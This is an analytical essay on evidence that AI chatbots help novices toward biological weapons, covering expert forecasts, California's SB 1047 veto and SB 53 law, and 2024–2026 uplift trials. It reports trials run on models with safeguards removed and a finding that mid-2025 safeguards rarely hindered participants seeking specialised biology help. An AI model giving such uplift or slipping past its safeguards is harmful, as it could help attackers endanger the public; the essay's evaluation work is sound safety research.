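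The same experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained abilities like this one. These figures don't establish that the risk had already risen fivefold, because the experts gave the higher one when they thought the ability was years away, and some may have imagined that a model with such a score would be far more useful in a laboratory than current models are. An expert who learned that models had already passed the test could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk or lower their opinion of the test. The survey shows that Amodei had a better sense of the pace of progress than most specialists did, but it is much weaker evidence on whether that pace led to danger.

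The evidence for "all the missing pieces" is much weaker. When his period began, everyone in Anthropic's trial still made critical mistakes, and ChatGPT agent gave advice that could waste months. The largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, later found that chatbots gave novices no significant advantage. The ASL-3 threshold requires only significant help, so a model could reach it while important pieces were still missing.

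Anthropic's later decisions moved in the direction he predicted. By 2026, the company had one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July at the end of the forecast period, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. That classification is a stronger position than "we cannot rule it out", but it is still a developer's assessment of its own model and came about two months after the forecast period ended.

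Because companies added safeguards, the absence of an AI-assisted attack cannot settle whether Amodei was right. The fairest test would give novices a laboratory and a 2026 model without safeguards, then compare them with novices who had only the internet. If the novices with the model still did no better, Amodei would have been right that models were improving quickly but wrong about how much the improvement would help an attacker.

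## California: a bill vetoed in 2024, a law signed in 2025

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2024, eight months after the RAND and OpenAI trials. On 29 September 2025, four months after Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, he signed SB 53, which also regulated those models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills, and both dealt with the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 required much less of AI companies, so new evidence may not explain why Newsom signed it.

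### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test each model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable care to prevent that harm, publish their safety measures, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and put a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, in charge of oversight. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon" that caused mass casualties. Wiener was also worried about cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks.

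### Lofgren's footnote

The most influential objection about evidence came from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress who had co-signed the December 2023 letter criticising AI safety research. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology Democrats, 2024).

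Her footnote for the first claim cites only the position paper on open-weight models by Kapoor and colleagues, which reports no experiment on biological weapons. The only biosecurity study they assessed in their framework was the October 2023 MIT study of Llama 2. They concluded that existing research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open-weight models. This supports Lofgren if she meant that good studies were scarce, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the danger is small. The paper is about open-weight models, whereas SB 1047 also covered closed ones.

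The closest thing to experimental support is in a footnote of the paper, where Kapoor and colleagues summarise the RAND and OpenAI trials as finding no significant increase in access to the information an attacker needs. Lofgren did not cite either trial, so a reader who wanted to see the data would have had to follow her footnote to the paper and then find the trials in the paper's own footnote.

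Her sentence can also mean two things. If she meant that no advanced model had yet caused mass casualties, she was right and nobody disagreed, but this is a poor objection to a bill meant to prevent the first case. If she meant that there was little evidence that a model could help cause them, she fairly described the public research in August 2024, as long as "little evidence" is not taken as evidence of safety.

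The paper gives firmer support to another of her objections. She feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they were liable for what others did with them. Kapoor and colleagues had written that such obligations are difficult, and perhaps impossible, for open developers to meet.

Lofgren's best argument was that SB 1047 expected companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), some of which did not yet exist, and that nobody had standardised tests to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm. This would be a problem even if the models were dangerous. The dispute over OpenAI's trial had shown how hard such testing was.

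On 19 August, after the Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that there was still a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". Anna Eshoo was another California Democrat in Congress. They repeated the complaint from December 2023 that AI safety researchers disagreed about the scope and definitions of their own field. They proposed that the federal government instead defend against AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They expected SB 1047 to have little effect on attackers, because California could not stop a developer in another state from releasing a model that Californians could download.

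This argument would still apply if chatbots gave people a great deal of uplift, though a government would then have good reason to control the tools and test the models as well.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener in a footnote to its letter to Newsom about the bill. Opponents of regulation were now building a chain of citations like the one critics had found behind the 2023 warnings.

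### The coalition's study

On 27 August 2024, eight business and policy groups urged Newsom to veto the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) lists the groups, which include the Bay Area Council, TechFreedom and the trade association NetChoice. In the copy of the appeal published by NetChoice (2024), they quoted the bill's definition of critical harm, which covers weapons, and called such harms "entirely theoretical". They pointed out that nobody had ever used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause a mass-casualty event. They also said "the latest independent academic research" had found that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat to humanity.

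The footnote leads to a page on ScienceDaily, a science news website. The research came from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, and the sentence the coalition quoted is almost identical to the opening of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The researchers ran thousands of experiments to find out whether language models develop "emergent abilities", meaning the ability to do tasks they have never come across. They concluded that three simpler things explain what the models can do: following instructions with the help of a few examples, memory, and skill with language.

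The release mentions no test of biology and no comparison between people with and without a chatbot, so the research it describes provides no evidence about biological uplift. A model could help an attacker without learning anything independently, just by explaining what it absorbed in training, as a good textbook could.

The release also says that the technology "can still be misused", and the passage the coalition quoted from the bill was about misuse by people. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The coalition left out both statements. Its use of the study was partly fair, because another of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, said in the same release that it would be premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats". But he was talking about AI systems that unexpectedly start to reason and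 plan, not about a person asking a chatbot for help with a weapon.

The coalition didn't mention RAND's null result, which would have been far better evidence for its case because it concerned one of the threats in the bill.

Chamber of Progress, one of the eight signatories, went further in public. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said the legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

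### Wiener's reply

Wiener had already answered the comparison with *The Terminator* in his 11 August reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the bill had nothing to do with that kind of threat and addressed "severe and very tangible risks" such as engineered pathogens and huge cyberattacks.

His evidence on biological weapons was mostly journalism and expert opinion. He wrote that national security experts "have shown" that AI models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability, and cited the Bloomberg article about Rocco Casagrande's box of test tubes. He quoted an expert who had tested one of the models and thought such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, who had worked on both of the 2023 MIT studies and expected that AI would soon be able to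 create new pathogens. He noted that OpenAI, Dario Amodei and NIST had identified the risk.

"Have shown" is too strong for this evidence, because none of it includes a comparison with the internet alone. Wiener called it "substantial evidence", but he did not mention the only two controlled trials on the question, which had made that comparison and whose results would have been awkward for him. Lofgren hadn't cited the trials directly either, though the two legislators were arguing about whether there was scientific evidence.

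Wiener was more convincing when his arguments depended less on proof of the danger. The largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have made this testing a legal requirement. He also argued that if legislators waited for testing standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. This is a good case for compulsory testing, since tests produce the evidence that was missing, but a weaker one for liability, which costs developers much more than testing if the danger turns out to be small.

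He also had eminent supporters. On the same day as Lofgren's first letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The professors were concerned about "the next generation of AI", and trials of 2023 models could do little to show whether that concern was justified.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

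Both chambers of the legislature passed SB 1047 easily. Only one of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in his veto message is about evidence.

He wrote that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he rejected the coalition's view that the danger was only theoretical. He disagreed with anyone who said "there's no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He named no studies and did not mention biological weapons.

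Newsom's veto is a poor example of a government concluding from null results that the warnings were false. A trajectory analysis would show how the abilities of AI models were changing. Neither the briefers of 2023 nor the trials of 2024 had supplied much evidence of this kind. This gap, which Newsom had identified, was the weakest part of the public case on both sides.

Newsom's longest objection was about scope. SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power, and he thought that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some merit in biology, where developers can build specialised models with relatively little computing power. But it supports covering more models, whereas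 most of the bill's opponents wanted to cover fewer.

Newsom also had the economy in mind. He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Many of the people lobbying him cared most about the economy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had attacked an earlier version of the bill for making company officers certify risks under penalty of perjury and for setting fines at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% after that. It added that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons. Even after lawmakers amended the perjury penalty, the trade association CCIA (2024) thought the liability rules would end large open-weight models. Google, Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in the House of Representatives also opposed the bill, according to Roll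 Call.

Almost all of these objections would have applied just as much if the 2024 trials had found large uplift. It is impossible to tell how much weight Newsom gave each reason, but opposition this broad would probably have existed without the null results. Supporters praised the veto for different reasons. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

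### What changed between March and June 2025

In the same month as the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help California find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

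It would be hard to call this group alarmist. Li had opposed SB 1047 and warned that its limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, as CalChamber (2024) reported. Five of the group's writers and advisers, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Daniel Zhang, had co-written the paper that Lofgren cited in a footnote. Bommasani and Anka Reuel had worked on the sceptical review of December 2024.

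The March draft recommended that companies be more open about how they make and operate AI models, according to CalMatters. It suggested, for example, that companies tell developers who build on their models about risks and vulnerabilities. The final version also centres on transparency, and recommends outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill.

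The final version adds that evidence of AI models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for novices "has grown, even since the release of the draft". It also says that AI companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps". Jackson (2025) also highlighted this change in her account of the final version, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

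The evidence came from AI developers. *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* follows the statement by mentioning OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. A *TIME* article, quoted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, described new evidence that AI was "on the cusp" of letting novices create biological threats and that it could help people find nuclear-grade uranium. The evidence about biological threats is presumably OpenAI's assessment of its own models. "On the cusp" means that the models did not yet have this ability, and the day after the final version of the report came out, OpenAI wrote that o3 was still below High capability in biology.

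This is evidence about a trend, which is what Newsom had asked for. "Has grown" is a modest claim, since it could be true even if the risk was still low. It is also better supported than the warnings of 2023, because by June 2025 developers were publishing test results for successive models, and Anthropic had released a controlled trial of people writing plans with Claude. But it still depended on companies' reports about their own products, which the experts judged worth taking seriously.

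The group also used a broader standard of evidence than Lofgren had. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers should consider "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They noted that medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but thought the science of testing AI was too immature for that approach. A broader standard is reasonable when one of the possible harms is a pandemic. By then there was more evidence than at the time of the veto, and the governor's advisers were also willing to count more kinds of it. Under their standard, some of the material Wiener had sent Lofgren in August 2024 would have counted.

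### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener quoted the statement about weapons and the sentence on capability jumps in a press release, *What They Are Saying*. He added OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets to the sentence on capability jumps as examples. He used the quotations to support the claim that more powerful models pose "increasing risks of catastrophic damage", and presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

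Wiener had a much better source than in 2024, when he relied on news articles and on warnings from companies and researchers. He could now quote experts the governor had chosen after vetoing the previous bill. AI companies had still supplied much of the underlying evidence, but a legislator who distrusted Amodei's motives would find it harder to dismiss academics who had recently been sceptical. Wiener acknowledged in the release that the group had not endorsed any legislation.

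The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September, describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as taking "a very light-touch approach". The main differences were these:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers using very large amounts of computing power, with annual revenue over $500 million |
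| Main duties | Test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each model |
| Liability | Liability for catastrophic harms | No new liability for harms, but civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down models in the developer's possession | No such requirement |
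| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |

Both bills protected whistleblowers and included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The coalition complained that SB 1047's final text had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. The incidents that companies must report under SB 53 include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats made possible by a model.

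### Was it the evidence or the lighter bill?

Newsom vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, when the evidence was weak, and signed a lighter one, SB 53, in 2025, when the evidence was stronger. These two decisions alone can't show whether the stronger evidence or the lighter requirements explain why he signed the second bill. To tell, we would need to know whether he would have signed SB 53 in 2024 and SB 1047 in 2025.

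In their August 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo supported SB 1047's provisions for CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and they called its newly added public reporting requirements "a positive change" that would show the models' true risks. All three are among the main parts of SB 53. Two of the most prominent critics of the evidence had therefore said they could accept much of the later law a year before it passed, at a time when the best public trials had found no significant uplift. They might still have opposed a state law, because they thought Congress should handle the issue.

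The timing of the California group's work also supports the lighter bill as the explanation. The group's draft recommended transparency in March 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and before the group wrote that the evidence had grown. The new evidence therefore can't have prompted the recommendation, though it may have added urgency.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 are another reason to doubt that he changed his mind about the danger. He wrote in 2024 that "safety protocols must be adopted", so he already accepted the basic aim. If his main concern had been that SB 1047 overlooked small but dangerous models, he should have disliked SB 53 too, because its main duties fall only on very large developers. SB 53 dropped the provisions the industry had fought hardest, which were the liability for catastrophic harms, the shutdown requirement and the new regulator.

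Li's position also fits this explanation. According to CalChamber, she criticised SB 1047 in 2024 as "overly and arbitrarily restrictive" and asked for uniform, well-reasoned rules. She could help lead a group that recommended disclosure without becoming more worried about weapons. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53, which the Assembly committee recorded, is also weak evidence of changed minds, because the Senate voted before the Assembly amended the bill in September.

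The evidence probably made some difference. People who had written two of the most careful sceptical papers put their names to a document stating that evidence of the risk was growing, which made it harder to call the harms "entirely theoretical". The document also gave Newsom the empirical analysis he had said was missing, so he could sign a second bill without seeming to contradict his veto. But a government that had become much more afraid of AI-assisted weapons would normally demand more from developers, and the second bill required less of them than the first. Its lighter requirements explain his signature better than the new evidence does.

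A disclosure law also makes sense to people who disagree about the danger, because those who believe the companies' warnings will want the public to see the safety plans, and skeptics will want to see the data. Critics had been unable to check the findings that Amodei described to senators in 2023. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, although they may redact them to protect intellectual property.

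## The 2026 trials: large gains on paper, little in the laboratory

Two uplift trials from February 2026 addressed several criticisms of the 2024 trials. One had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, and the other gave them long, difficult problems to solve on paper or on a computer. Participants in both could use leading models from mid-2025. The results differed, so anyone who wanted to play the danger up or down had a new trial to cite.

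### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Their 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than most of the public.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group with the internet alone. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, whereas those in RAND's trial kept their safeguards.

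All participants took a four-hour course on using chatbots and then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

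The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The two organisations might have hoped for different results, which helps the trial's credibility.

Before the participants started, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). This prevented a repeat of the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial, where the result depended on which measure was treated as the main one. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers and, after the trial had ended, lowered the standard for the virus task. They made both changes before they knew who was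 in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

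None of these differences was statistically significant. The chatbot group led on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where its members also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared several tasks in two ways without correcting for the number of comparisons, and people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who drop out.

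The low success rate in both groups is at least as important as the lack of a difference between them. Of the 153 participants, 144 did not complete the core tasks, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours. A determined attacker could take longer, but would also have to find a laboratory and the materials.

### What went wrong for the chatbot users

Chatbot users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of use does not explain their failures. However, four in ten never uploaded an image, although images might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. People who uploaded more images or used the chatbots more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, so it is unclear how much using the chatbots differently would have helped.

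The chatbots were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were much worse at the DNA task. Participants needed them to analyse sequences and recommend components, and they often got these wrong. Chatbot users ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to order the right ones. A later re-examination of their notebooks found that many had made mistakes before starting any hands-on work.

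Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had chatbots came to find them less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

### The effects that the trial could have missed

If chatbots really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about five people with only the internet and ten with chatbots would succeed on average in groups of this size. That difference would not be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided exact test, which calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed. If five people in the internet group succeed, at least 13 in the chatbot group must succeed for that probability to fall below 5%. With a true rate of 13.2%, 13 or more people in that group would succeed only about one time in five.

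But the internet group could have had more or fewer than five successes. Averaging over all the possible numbers gives a statistical power of about 28%, so a trial like this one would miss a true doubling about seven times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group. Their own estimate of the power, for a doubling of the odds, is slightly higher at 36%, presumably because they assumed a less strict test.

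By the calculation used earlier for the 2024 trials, someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely would still think it about 43% likely after a null result from a trial with 28% power. The chatbot group's slightly lower completion rate is a reason to lower that estimate somewhat further.

Four successes against five is very weak evidence for any conclusion because, as Active Site put it, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with loose assumptions about the effect and revises them using the data. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. With it, they estimated that access to chatbots multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The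 estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, but the raw completion rates give 0.79. They differ because the raw ratio depends on only nine people, while the model also counts how everyone else did on each task. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less authority than the main measure. It is still the better guide to the size of the effect because it uses far more of the data.

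The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. A few especially able or persistent people could therefore put their group ahead at almost every step. On this evidence, a modest benefit is likely but not established.

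### Large gains on written problems

Zhang and colleagues ran the other February trial. Most of them worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and without. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, either with chatbots or without. The tasks came from eight tests.

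After adjustment for differences between people and questions, chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Novices with chatbots still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

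Experts without chatbots took four of the tests, and the novices with chatbots outscored them on three. On a test about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On another set of laboratory questions, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. Many participants would have done better by copying a good model's answer. The clearest exception was a test of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with chatbots scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have raised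 their scores.

Chatbots gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people with access to them scored 53% and people without access scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important scientific paper for the task, and they suspect that this removed much of the difficulty. If so, chatbots may help on other tasks partly by finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

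Participants with chatbots were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without chatbots. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues were most struck that about 90% of the participants with chatbots gave no indication that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty. They concluded that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because some participants already had experience in testing models, and SecureBio's virology test, one of the eight, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard should let many of its questions through. The result does show that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely stopped people from getting help with specialised biology.

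### Three smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot study of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Over three days, they attempted a common procedure with laboratory bacteria. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and five could use only the internet.

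On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one person without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed the procedure, and chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the study cannot show what either group would have achieved without that help. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers said, but also with no uplift.

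The pilot was more useful for the researchers' observations of people working. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use voice and video, but it kept telling participants to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, describes a trial in which experts rather than novices wrote protocols for a virology task. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card's tests, protocols by participants with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and almost 12 for those with only the internet.

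These are large differences, but nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures (5.6) than those with its successor, Opus 4.6, which suggests that gaps of about one failure between models may be noise. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Both tests were on paper, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

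The newest of the three trials is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection, which makes open-weight models, asked 20 people without science backgrounds to spend five hours writing a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, its new model, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, then wrote that it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

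The trial cannot support that conclusion because it compared Beam only with Kimi K3 and had no internet-only group. It could at most show that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, and with 17 scores of zero it could barely show that. The novice who scored 56 also deserves more attention than Reflection gave them. If one beginner in ten can get much further than the rest in an afternoon, the median is the wrong measure, because an attack needs only one success.

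Refusals may partly explain the zeros. In a separate test, Beam declined about 65% of high-risk biological requests, and Reflection does not report removing Beam's safeguards for the trial, as a real attacker could. Lack of knowledge does not explain the zeros, since Beam scored 52% on the written questions of SecureBio's virology test, where experts averaged 21%.

### Why the results can all be true

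Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two February trials. Converted from odds into success rates, the gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial was between about 2.4 and 5.3 times. Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of about 2.6 times, so the two ranges barely overlap.

Model age does not explain the gap either, because both trials used mostly the same generation of models. It matters more in comparisons with the Los Alamos pilot, which used an older model, or the Mythos Preview trial, which used a newer one.

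A written question needs one good answer, while a laboratory procedure needs a long series of decisions and physical actions, and a mistake may not show up for days. In the laboratory trial, the chatbot group had its largest lead in growing cells, which takes manual skill, and fell slightly behind on assembling DNA, which began with analysis. It is therefore too simple to say that chatbots help with thinking but not with manual work.

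In the other trial, Zhang and colleagues found that people with chatbots scored 78% on a computer-based DNA design task, while people without them scored 17%. This suggested that chatbots would also help with the DNA task in the laboratory. But Zhang's participants could program, and their task ended with the design. Participants in the laboratory, few of whom could tell good advice from bad, had to choose components, build with them and find out later whether they had chosen correctly.

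*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The Mythos Preview trial fits this idea, since experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The trial does not prove the idea, because none of these trials gave novices and experts the same task with the same model.

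Novices in both February trials had trouble getting good answers from the models and knowing when to believe them, but the problem differed between the trials. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense because the model alone would have scored twice as high. In the laboratory trial, the same deference could lead someone to order the wrong materials. Telling novices to trust the chatbot would therefore have raised their scores on many of the tests, but might have made some of them less successful in the laboratory. Models that make fewer mistakes would reduce this problem even if the novices did not improve.

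A briefer who said in 2025 that chatbots could help beginners match experts on difficult biology questions was correct for several tests. But the briefer would have had no good evidence for concluding that those beginners could also do the experts' laboratory work, and the largest trial has since made it unlikely that those models had a dramatic effect there.

### How forecasters responded

The laboratory trial had a great advantage over the 2024 trials because people had recorded their expectations. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

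The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because each category of forecaster had so few people. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people skilled at laboratory work know how well beginners will do at it.

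If the median forecast had been right, the trial would have had about a 70% chance of finding a significant difference. Its null result is therefore fairly strong evidence against what most of these forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a doubling from a much lower starting point.

The forecasters had also estimated the chance that human activity would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible response, since the trial had shown that laboratory work was harder for novices than most people thought but had ruled out little about later models.

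The forecasters did not expect the chatbot group's success rate to rise quickly. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. But they said that a new trial in which 25% of chatbot users succeeded, against 5% of people with only the internet, would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. They had therefore said in advance which result would worry them, which briefers and sceptics had rarely done in 2023 and 2024.

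### Who used which result

People were less inclined than in 2024 to treat a null result as proof of safety, but some still did. Either side could quote the summary by Hong and colleagues, who wrote that chatbots had not made beginners much more likely to finish difficult laboratory work, but that people who had them did slightly better overall.

The day after the paper appeared, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a commentary by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). He thought the trial showed that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from question benchmarks. But he warned that it would be "a mistake to see it as replacing all other safety testing", because the trial examined only one kind of threat and may have underestimated what people could do with more practice or better tools.

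Unlike opponents of regulation after the 2024 trials, Righetti also concluded that companies should develop safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them, since good safeguards take months to build. Four new leading models had come out while his trial was running. He proposed large trials about twice a year, and reported that his own had cost $1.9 million, a modest sum for the AI industry. He thought the main shortage was of people able to run such trials.

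Other researchers in the field were similarly careful. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites the laboratory trial as a null result with limited statistical power that still suggests some uplift. The September review called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. Both descriptions are accurate.

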